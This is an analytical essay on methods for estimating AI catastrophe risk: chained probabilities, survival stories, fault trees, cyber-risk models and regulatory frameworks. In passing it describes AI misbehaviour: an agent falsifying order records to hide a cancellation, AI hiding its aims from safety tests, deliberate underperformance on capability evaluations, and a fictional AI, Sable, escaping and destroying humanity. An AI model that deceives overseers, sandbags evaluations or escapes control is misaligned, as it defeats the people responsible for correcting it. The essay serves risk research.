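People often fail to update on the earlier stages. Silver had probably imagined the later stages as they looked in 2015, when Trump seemed weak, and not as they would look after four victories. Suppose, to use invented figures, that in 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump's support was solid, so that he would pass each stage with probability 0.9. Otherwise his support was shallow, and he would pass each with probability 0.4. Any one stage, considered alone, then has a probability of

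(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.5

But each stage Trump passes makes it more likely that his support is solid. The correct conditional probabilities for the six stages are therefore 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. Their product is about 11%, seven times the result of using 50% for every stage. Once Trump has passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the markets' estimate.

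Other invented figures would fit equally well. Traders in the markets also knew how large Trump's victories were and which rivals had dropped out, so the 74% reflects more than his passing four stages. Still, the example shows that someone can give every stage a sensible probability and get a badly wrong answer by multiplying them. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition on earlier stages rarely change their minds enough, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one.

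People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 1. A process with 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, will succeed about 67% of the time, but someone who never gives a step more than 90% will put the total at 12% at most. A sceptic can therefore lower the total by listing more stages. Yudkowsky points out that the markets' 74% meant roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Both numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up.

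The remaining habit is to ignore other routes to the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later summary of the argument, notes that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight, Silver's sixth stage, never took place. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning a majority of delegates, which settles the nomination, and a 30% chance of leading without a majority, which means a convention fight with even odds. The chance of nomination is 0.6 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75. An analyst who assumes that every leader has to survive a fight will multiply the total chance of leading by the chance of winning the fight and get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

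### Whether Carlsmith made these mistakes

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and listed much the same dangers himself. He also tried to condition on earlier premises, and raised the chance of a trillion-dollar failure considerably once he assumed that safe systems were much harder to build and that people had strong reasons to build systems anyway. He may not have raised it enough. If the fourth and fifth premises should have been 80% and 60% instead of 65% and 40%, the total would be 9.5%. Reviewers who found one premise likely also tended to find the others likely, which suggests that a few general beliefs drive all six answers, though there were too few reviewers to establish this.

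To see whether the number of premises mattered, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.046

This is close to the original 5%, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he already knew the longer version's answer, was trying to keep his figures consistent, and doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias.

Carlsmith described his total as a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some premise were false. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, for example, or build one out of scientific curiosity when the commercial incentives were weak. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, a figure he gives only as an afterthought and calls "especially unprincipled". At least one premise fails in about 95% of the futures in his calculation, so adding this much assumes that catastrophe happens anyway in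 1% or 2% of them. Anyone who thinks it happens in 10% of them would have to add 9.5 points, which would nearly triple the total. The premises are supposed to capture most of the risk, but whether they do depends on the size of this addition.

### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death would later be revived. Kaufman multiplied the chances of getting past each of a long list of possible failures, and Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

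Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities, as a footnote to the estimate explained. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not already collapsed. He also saw no important alternative to scanning the brain and simulating it, because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic that he gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance. He wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the overall probability had passed a threshold he had set beforehand, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

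Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and update fully on all of them. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example. On Kaufman's figures, the freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, one likely explanation is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make several later failures less likely. Someone who considers the steps one at a time will easily miss this connection.

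Kaufman argued more generally that two disputed cases are weak evidence about whether the method helps. Businesses use it all the time to estimate what share of potential customers will complete every step of a purchase, and he thinks they do much better this way than by guessing the final share directly. But a business can count how many customers complete each step, and those counts are already conditional because only people who complete one step reach the next. Nobody has such counts for Carlsmith's premises, so the success of businesses supports multiplying probabilities when the estimates are good, but doesn't show that people can make good estimates about AI.

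The chain rule is a theorem, so if a correctly multiplied product is wrong, either at least one input is wrong or the product is the probability of a narrower event than the one being asked about. Carlsmith adds that estimating the conclusion directly, or in very few steps, can hide how many things have to happen. Yudkowsky advises against multiplying conditional probabilities altogether, which goes further than his examples justify. Someone who says "10%" without listing any steps has still made a judgment about all of them, but critics can't check those judgments.

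### Adding too many small chances

The same habits can make an event look too likely. Someone reluctant to assign probabilities near 1 will probably also be reluctant to assign probabilities near 0. If 20 mutually exclusive routes lead to a catastrophe and each has a true probability of 0.1%, the total is 2%. An analyst who never assigns anything a probability below 2% will get 40%. Each new route, however absurd, raises that estimate by another two percentage points, just as each new stage lowers the estimate of someone who multiplies.

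Kaufman ran into this problem in his first cryonics estimate. He had included "something else goes wrong" at several points, and together these entries gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for reasons he hadn't thought of. After discussing the list with other people, he decided it was nearly complete and cut most of that probability. He had overestimated many small chances of failure, which is the same error as underestimating the stages' chances of success, since giving each of 20 stages a 90% chance of going well also means giving each a 10% chance of going badly.

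Overlap between scenarios makes matters worse. Kaufman imagines a person who gives a 50% chance to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. These numbers are consistent only if any war would be against both countries. If only one of the two wars could happen, their 50% chances would add up to certain war. Someone listing ways that AI could cause a catastrophe can make this mistake by counting "an AI system hacks the power grid" and "an AI system takes over vital infrastructure" as separate routes.

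### Asking what has to go right

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with humanity's survival and ask what could bring it about. They describe four possibilities:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- extremely powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity;
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

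They call these technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins and surviving if any of them lands heads. They estimate the chance that each story succeeds if the previous ones have failed, then multiply the chances of failure. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population or a loss of autonomy within a few thousand years, so their totals are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's figure for 2070.

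| Imagined estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times smaller than the pessimist's. The paper applies this factor to the chances of survival, but those differ only about threefold. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable because each story faces a serious difficulty. A ban, for example, would need the whole world to agree even though each country had a reason to carry on. They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus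 together an 80% chance can stay below 5% only if they think alignment or oversight has a more than 75% chance of succeeding in the remaining cases.

*AI Survival Stories* uses a model with the same structure as Carlsmith's, since denying any one of his premises also gives a way to survive. Carlsmith's critics can object that each step towards disaster is speculative. But anyone who disputes *AI Survival Stories* has to say which way of surviving will work, and each of those sounds speculative too.

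Consider a cautious person who gives no specific claim about the distant future more than a 30% chance. Someone asks this person whether AI will overcome the scientific barriers, whether humanity will then fail to ban it, whether the systems will then have destructive goals, and whether oversight will then fail. The answer is 30% each time, so the chance of destruction is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8%

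On another day someone asks the same person whether barriers will hold, whether a ban will work, whether alignment will succeed and whether oversight will succeed, again assuming that the earlier rescues have failed. The answer is still 30% each time, so each rescue fails with probability 0.7:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%

The person was equally cautious both times, but one answer is thirty times the other. The inputs contradict each other, since the chance that a ban works and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and here they add up to 60%. Asking each question both ways would reveal the contradiction. Scaling each pair up to 100% gives 50% for every question and 6.25% for destruction, but that only treats the two wordings equally. The person would still need evidence about bans and oversight to justify moving away from 50%.

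Carlsmith also restated his premises as ways catastrophe could be avoided, such as a 35% chance that the systems would not be feasible by 2070, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. But he chose these figures to agree with his earlier ones. It would be a much better test to give the original premises to some people and the restated ones to others.

### Replies to the survival stories

Even complete ignorance doesn't determine a single probability of destruction. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, starts by giving each survival story a 50% chance, which makes the probability of destruction 6.25%. But the best way to oversee powerful AI may be with other AI, which works only if some AI is aligned. Splitting oversight equally into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't gives oversight a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, and raises the probability of destruction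 to 9.4%. Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, which relies on a ban, and gets 10.4%.

If the person imagined a world without aligned AI before giving oversight 50%, that number already accounts for the failure of alignment, and cutting it again counts the failure twice. If they just wrote down 50% because they had no idea, they made the same mistake Silver probably made, and made destruction look less likely than they should have.

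Grossi also considers survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving them a 50% chance as a group halves the original 6.25% probability of destruction to 3.1%. If the group contains four stories, each with a 50% chance, the probability falls to 0.39%. Someone who knows nothing can therefore defend anything from 0.39% to 10.4%, depending on how they divide up the possibilities. Grossi concludes that nobody can put a sensible number on the unknown stories.

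*Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) combines the two approaches because each can overlook stories. Destruction stories give a lower bound on the risk, since some routes to catastrophe will be missing, and survival stories give an upper bound, since some ways to survive will be missing. For example, the survival stories might omit a world with many misaligned systems, none strong enough to defeat the rest, in which each prevents the others from taking over. If someone's destruction stories add up to 4% and their survival stories leave a 15% chance of destruction, the risk should lie between the two. If the lower bound is 20% and the upper bound is 6%, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

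This is a useful check, but it protects only against missing stories. The strong optimist's upper bound of 0.01% in the table is worthless if the 90% chances are too high. The cautious person's 0.8% and 24% would pass the check even though the inputs behind them are inconsistent.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by considering the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. An unlisted reason is possible but would be surprising. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because we know from experience why friends miss parties but have no experience of a civilisation dealing with machines far more capable than itself.

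Multiplying forward can also overstate the risk if a step is left out. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that the case against alignment shows at most that AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's, not that they will destroy humanity. Countries have conflicting goals too, and most conflicts do not end in annihilation. Suppose powerful AI systems come into conflict with people in 70% of cases, and half of those conflicts would lead to destruction if oversight failed. Alignment then fails in the relevant sense only 35% of the time, and using 70% doubles the estimated risk. One reply is that countries deter one another because they are roughly comparable in strength, whereas humans may be unable to deter a much stronger AI, and that over thousands of years a conflict has many chances to turn out badly. These are reasons to put the second probability above one half,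 but not at 100%.

Kate Vredenburgh, another philosopher who replied, questions whether one success is enough. Some risks build up slowly. Before the financial crisis, banks ran down their cash reserves for years, and nothing seemed wrong until the system could no longer absorb a shock. AI that never becomes extremely powerful could still weaken many connected institutions in this way, so a technical plateau might not save humanity by itself. If each of the four stories independently has a 50% chance of coming true and one is enough, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. If humanity needs at least two, the probability is 31%, and if it needs all four, 94%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI capable of destroying humanity over centuries would not count as a plateau under their definition. That keeps the model consistent, but anyone who accepts the definition has to lower the probability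 of a plateau, which is the first number in the calculation.

Attempting one safeguard may even make another less likely to work. Grossi imagines an accident that leads people to cut off funding for AI research. Someone eventually builds a powerful system anyway, and by then the methods for controlling it are out of date. Oversight may therefore be less likely to work after a failed ban than if nobody had tried one. Neither case has a ban in force, so an estimate of whether oversight will work has to consider why there is no ban.

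### Uncertainty about the inputs

Everyone who fills in such a model is unsure of the numbers. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that accounting for this uncertainty makes the estimated risk much lower. Bates asked people interested in AI risk for estimates based on a version of Carlsmith's argument, and 42 answered. The usual ways of summarising their answers put the risk from out-of-control AI somewhere around 10% to 50%. After analysing the uncertainty in each step, Bates gave a best estimate of 1.6% and concluded that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. The estimate drops because the model multiplies the probabilities of all the steps, so one low probability is enough to make the whole risk small.

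Suppose a catastrophe needs six links, and each link's true probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, independently of the others. Nobody knows which links have which probability. The average for each link is 0.6.

| Links at 0.9 | Chance of this combination | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 5.9% |
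| 5 | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53.1% |

The mean risk, weighted by the chance of each combination, is 4.7%. Ignoring the uncertainty and calculating 0.6^6 gives the same result, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. But the median risk is only 2.0%, and there is a 66% chance that the true risk is below the mean, because a few dangerous combinations pull the mean up.

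Bates is right that we may well live in a world where the risk is lower than the average suggests, but that doesn't make the probability of catastrophe lower. Someone who has to bet on the outcome without knowing which combination is real should use 4.7%, since that is how often catastrophe would happen across all the combinations. The median is useful for deciding what research to fund. If most of the danger lies in a third of the possible worlds, it is worth finding out whether we live in one of them, and Bates recommends spending much more on research that could tell us.

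The calculation also assumes that the links vary independently, which is doubtful. If one underlying fact, such as how hard it is to control AI systems' goals, set the probabilities of all six links to 0.9 or all six to 0.3, the mean risk would be (0.531 + 0.0007)/2, or about 27%, nearly six times the result under independence. The same effect made Trump's chances better than 1.6%. A simulation that drew each link from a different survey respondent would miss this effect, because it would mix one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about regulation. Carlsmith also tried sampling the probabilities of his premises from ranges, and warned that this failed to capture some of the correlations between them.

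Links can also move in opposite directions. If obvious dangers make people more careful, companies may deploy fewer systems in a world where alignment is hard. If one of two links is 0.9 and the other is 0.3, their product is 0.27 whichever link is higher. If the links were instead independent, and each equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, the product would average 0.36. Uncertainty can therefore raise the mean risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the width of the ranges alone does not determine which.

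## Fault trees and event trees in engineering and AI regulation

Engineers have reasoned backward from disasters for decades without assuming a single chain of events. They try to list every possible cause of a failure, and record which causes are enough on their own and which have to occur together. The resulting diagram is called a fault tree. Engineers often pair it with an event tree, which runs forward from a mishap.

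### A fault tree for one incident

The outcome at the top of a fault tree is called the top event. An OR gate means any one of the causes beneath it is enough to produce the event above, and an AND gate means all of them have to happen. The engineer keeps splitting causes until someone can estimate how likely each one is.

Suppose the agent from the supply-chain story orders medicines for a hospital. The top event is that the hospital runs out of insulin because the agent wrongly cancelled an order. This happens only if the agent cancels the order AND nobody notices in time. The agent might cancel because it has learned to cut costs in a way its developer did not intend, OR because an attacker has fed it false instructions. The cancellation goes unnoticed if an automatic check AND a human reviewer miss it, OR if the order records fail, since both safeguards rely on them.

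| Failure | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Unintended aims lead the agent to cancel an order | 4% a year |
| An attacker gets the agent to cancel an order | 1% a year |
| The order records fail | 2% per cancellation |
| The automatic check misses the cancellation | 10% per cancellation |
| The reviewer misses the cancellation | 20% per cancellation |

If these failures are independent, the calculation takes three steps:

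P(wrong cancellation) = 1 − (0.96 × 0.99) = 0.0496

P(nobody notices) = 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.0396

P(hospital runs out) = 0.0496 × 0.0396 ≈ 0.002

The hospital should therefore expect such a shortage about once in 500 years.

Engineers also look for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that suffice for the top event. This tree has four:

- unintended aims and failed records (0.08%);
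- an attack and failed records (0.02%);
- unintended aims, a missed check and a missed review (0.08%);
- an attack, a missed check and a missed review (0.02%).

An author who worked backward from the shortage and kept one answer at each stage would find just one of these. The story in which a misaligned agent gets past both the check and the reviewer is probably the most natural to tell, but it accounts for only about 40% of the risk. The hospital can also use the tree to choose a remedy. Either a perfect backup of the records or a reviewer who never missed anything would halve the risk, but the backup is probably much easier to get.

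### The same incident told forward

An event tree for this incident starts when the agent wrongly cancels the order.

| What happens next | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The records work and the check catches the cancellation | 88.2% | The order goes through on time |
| The check misses it, but the reviewer catches it | 7.8% | A close call |
| The check and the reviewer both miss it | 2.0% | The hospital runs out |
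| The records fail | 2.0% | The hospital runs out |

The two bad branches add up to 3.96%. Multiplying that by the 4.96% chance of a wrong cancellation gives the same 0.2% as before, because both trees use the same assumptions.

The event tree adds the harmless outcomes, which a story built backward leaves out. About 96% of wrong cancellations have no consequences, and there should be roughly two close calls for every shortage. The hospital can compare that ratio with the one in its own logs. If it had recorded twenty close calls and no shortages, its safeguards would probably be better than the tree assumes.

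An event tree can also continue past the shortage. If the hospital borrows insulin in time in 90% of cases, patients are harmed only about once in 5,000 years. But this event tree begins after the cancellation, so it would never have led anyone to the attacker, which is a good reason to draw a fault tree as well.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

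The analysts started with an event such as a burst cooling pipe and drew an event tree from it. At each branch they asked whether a safety system, such as the emergency cooling or the containment building, worked. They had little data on whole safety systems failing in an accident, so they drew a fault tree for each system and traced its failure back to pumps, valves and operators' mistakes, for which they had better data. The fault trees supplied the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

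An AI threat model could use the same division of labour. An event tree would have one branch for whether safety tests reveal an agent's unintended aims. A fault tree beneath it would list the reasons the tests might fail: they never covered the relevant situation, the staff dismissed a warning, or the agent hid its aims.

The study put the chance of a reactor's core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty. The panel could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

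### Causes missing from the tree

A fault tree includes only the causes its author thought of, and readers are bad at noticing the missing ones. In 1978, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. It had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated the share of starting failures each branch caused, and on average attributed about 8% to the seventh.

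Other people saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it 14%. Professional mechanics did better, but they gave the category 22% when their answers to the full tree implied about 44%. They had an average of 15 years' experience and certainly knew about ignition systems.

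Some of this may come from how people sort causes, since someone who sees no branch for the starting system might reasonably count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. That explanation is less plausible for vandalism. Support theory also predicts the same result, because people give too little weight to possibilities that a description doesn't mention.

Leaving causes out of a fault tree can distort judgments of AI risk in two ways. If an analyst adds up the probabilities of the listed causes, the total will be too low. If readers already have a total in mind and divide it among the listed causes, they will overestimate the importance of those causes. A tree that lists only cyberattacks, engineered epidemics and a robot uprising could therefore lead people to underestimate the overall risk from AI and overestimate the risk from robots.

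### An early tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster caused by an AI far more intelligent than people in every respect. Six conditions have to hold:

- an AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself;
- people build an AI capable of starting that process;
- attempts to contain it fail;
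- attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it does not adopt safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

The top of the tree resembles Carlsmith's list of premises, but the lower levels include alternatives. For example, the first self-improving AI could be a new design or a digital copy of a human brain, and the copy would require scanning a brain, translating the scan and running a simulation. Many levels also have an "other" branch for possibilities that nobody has identified. Barrett and Baum did not estimate probabilities because they considered many of them highly uncertain and thought rigorous estimates would take much more research.

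Barrett and Baum were also unsure how some of the causes combine. Their tree lists four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself, such as safe goals and goals that stay the same as the AI changes. Any one measure might be enough, so that safety fails only if all four do, or all four might be necessary, so that safety fails if any one does. They therefore marked the gate "AND/OR?".

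The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter more than the probabilities. As with the four survival stories, if each of four measures has an even chance of working, the chance of overall failure is 6% when one success is enough (an AND gate) and 94% when all four are needed (an OR gate). Barrett and Baum suggest that an analyst could assign a probability to each type of gate. Even odds would give a 50% chance of failure, but that figure would come from the assumed odds and not from knowledge about AI.

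The two gates are also easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail or if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, which describes an OR gate. They then explain that the AI gains its decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent and nothing contains it, which describes an AND gate. If the two failures are independent and each has a 50% chance, the OR gate gives 75% and the AND gate 25%. Few readers would notice the difference in an ordinary story, but anyone drawing a fault tree has to choose one gate or the other.

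The model is now mostly of historical interest. It predates today's language models and covers only AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world. Barrett and Baum also assumed, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its destiny would not in itself be a catastrophe. The supply-chain story would therefore end in their top event only if the agents went on to do something worse.

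### Systems that can defeat their own safeguards

Engineers can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators, lines, transformers and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* explains that this works badly for modern AI because a neural network does not divide neatly into components with known failure rates, and because an AI system may fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram.

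The calculation in the hospital example assumed independence, meaning that the agent's aims had no effect on the order records. Suppose instead that an agent with unintended aims always falsifies the records to hide what it has done. The check and the reviewer are then useless against it, and unintended aims become a minimal cut set by themselves. The chance of a shortage rises from 0.2% to about 4% a year, even though every number in the table is the same.

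Assessors who use the framework look for such possibilities by working through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They ask how these interact and consider harm from incompetence as well as competence. They then record their evidence and assumptions and place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, because past cases are too few to support precise figures.

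Multiplying broad probability bands can produce a much broader one. Suppose the chance that a dangerous capability exists is between 10% and 100%, the chance that someone then misuses it is between 1% and 10%, and the chance that the misuse causes serious harm is also between 1% and 10%. The product lies between 0.001% and 1%. That range fairly reflects how little the assessor knows, but a regulator with a limit of 0.1% could not use it to tell whether the system was acceptable.

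### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI published a more ambitious method in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the yearly damage from one type of attack by multiplying four quantities:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised each of the four factors by 30%, the expected damage would nearly triple, because 1.3^4 is about 2.9. An analyst who looked only at whether AI made attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase.

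The researchers work backward from a successful attack and split it into steps, much as in a fault tree. They first estimate the chance of success at each step without AI, using past attack rates, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews these estimates. Experts then give a range for each step's chance of success if the attackers had AI systems that could solve increasingly difficult test problems. A simulation draws thousands of values from these ranges and combines them into an overall estimate.

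Splitting an attack into more steps makes each step easier to estimate, but it can also bring back the problem seen in the example of the car that would not start. An expert who estimates how likely hackers are to break into a network can allow for methods that nobody has listed. Once the model lists particular methods, the estimate leaves out any others. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting when choosing further steps would add more error than it removes.

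Such models normally include a "leak" term, an allowance for causes not in the diagram. The researchers acknowledge that they have not covered every path, but set the term to zero for simplicity, which lowers the estimate. In the hospital example, a 0.1% chance of a shortage from an unlisted cause would raise the total from 0.2% to 0.3%.

To test whether an expert reviewer was paying attention, they also sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer, and someone who can spot a planted error may still accept a plausible figure that is wrong.

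Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they approached 43 human experts and recruited nine. They also gave the same questions to a language model that played five experts with different backgrounds.

The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The experts' final estimate of how much AI increased the damage could be more than ten times the model's. Moderate differences can produce a gap this large when they are multiplied together. If three quantities are each 55% lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth.

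The language model alone estimated AI's effect for the other eight attacks, although a human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. AI as it stood in 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce the damage in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The rationales generated for the simulated experts were that AI tools could mislead and hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which contributed to the apparent reduction.

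A narrower range can lower an average even when the most likely value goes up. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that 10 attacks a year are most likely without AI, with a range from 5 to 100, which gives a mean of 24. A simulated expert estimates that 11 attacks are most likely with AI, with a range from 8 to 16. The mean falls to 11, so AI seems to prevent more than half of the attacks, although the expert thought it would make them slightly more common.

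The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures are also dated, since they describe AI as of October 2025, and they leave out how defenders might respond, including by using AI themselves. Leaving out defenders' responses probably makes the estimates too high, while the missing paths make them too low. Because the researchers published their steps, a critic can see where the apparent drop in espionage came from, which would have been much harder if they had only stated that AI makes espionage less damaging.

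### Meta's framework and the EU code

The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework starts from a short list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people who could not otherwise make them. Meta then describes scenarios that would lead to each outcome and asks whether its AI model would uniquely enable one of them. If so, the framework calls for Meta to stop developing the model.

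The word "uniquely" causes trouble when several companies' models sit under the same OR gate. Suppose an attacker needs help with one step and any of five models could provide it. No single model is unique, so all five could pass the test, even though the attack would be impossible without at least one of them. A fault tree with all five models would show the problem, but a company that examines only its own model may not see it.

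The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader, covering loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Measure 3.3 calls for "systemic risk modelling" by the providers of the most advanced models, and the code separately calls for them to estimate the risk. Under the code, a provider could therefore start with a list of scenarios like Meta's, but would still have to judge how likely and how severe the harm was. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code.

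The code requires state-of-the-art methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that it does not define them and that experts have not agreed on what they are. An AI company could therefore submit one carefully written story for each risk and call it state of the art, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for rejecting it. US aviation rules are much more specific, and under them, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

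Touzet and colleagues propose that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers don't yet understand their systems well enough to offer such guarantees, so AI risk management depends much more on the estimates.

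### Unlisted failures and untested estimates

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who found no objective way to decide when a list of scenarios is long enough. Some concluded that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. Such methods would be useful for comparing safeguards but poorly suited to showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound. The lower bound itself holds only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high.

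Adding detail to a risk model does not necessarily improve it. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating every correlation would require data that nobody has, so a simpler model may be more accurate.

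Validating the models is harder still. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but there is no record of AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Researchers can test individual steps, such as by measuring how much better novice hackers perform with an AI system than without it. They can also check whether a slight change in one uncertain input greatly changes the result. These checks can expose a bad model, but a model that passes them may still omit the most important cause.

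The workshop's participants therefore favoured building several models with different structures. A company may only need to know which safeguard reduces the expected damage most, and two models might give the same answer even if their damage estimates differ tenfold. The difference matters, however, when deciding whether a system is safe enough to release.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they share a source of error. SaferAI's method relies on tests of what AI systems can do, and Murray and colleagues warn that such tests may miss abilities, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately performed badly. Every risk model that used those results would then underestimate the risk, even if the models agreed closely.

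## The argument that the outcome is easier to predict than the route

Someone who plays chess against the program Stockfish will almost certainly lose, although nobody can predict which moves will beat them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that if anyone uses today's methods to build an AI much smarter than people, everyone will die, and that they can be confident of this without knowing how it will happen. If they are right, starting from the catastrophe is a reasonable way to forecast it, because a mistake about any single route hardly matters.

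The book's website compares a superintelligence to the chess engine Stockfish in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Predicting Stockfish's moves would require playing at least as well as Stockfish, but predicting the winner is easy. Yudkowsky and Soares think that as an AI gets smarter, its actions will become harder to foresee, but it will become easier to foresee that it will get its way.

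### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim for Sable

The second of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable. A company named Galvanic trains Sable and sets it to work on a large batch of mathematics problems. Sable escapes, gathers resources and causes a pandemic, and in the end humanity dies out.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that their story about Sable "isn't a prediction". Each choice they made may seem plausible, but the conjunction rule implies that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few such choices. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they explain that they set the story in the near future because it is easier to write about, not because they are sure AI will advance that fast. They expect the real future to be full of odd details that readers would find hard to believe, so they call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".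 *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says they also made events slow and easy to follow, though they think Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent much faster.

They make a stronger claim about the ending. In the website's list of questions about the story, they call it their best guess about what is physically possible. They also say that Sable had many other ways to reach it. But they base their case on the arguments in the first part of the book, and they invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story. In their experience, hopeful stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

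That exercise is useful, but as with failure stories, a reader can find each story far-fetched and still be right to expect the ending they share.

### When the endpoint is predictable

Yudkowsky and Soares state the condition for their argument themselves: "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable." With C for the catastrophe, the calculation is

P(C) = the sum, over all routes, of P(route) × P(C|route)

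The sum has to include routes that end well, so each route in this formula stops before the outcome, at the point where some AI could overpower humanity. P(C|route) is the chance that catastrophe follows. The sum leaves out futures in which nobody builds such an AI, because the book's title begins with "if".

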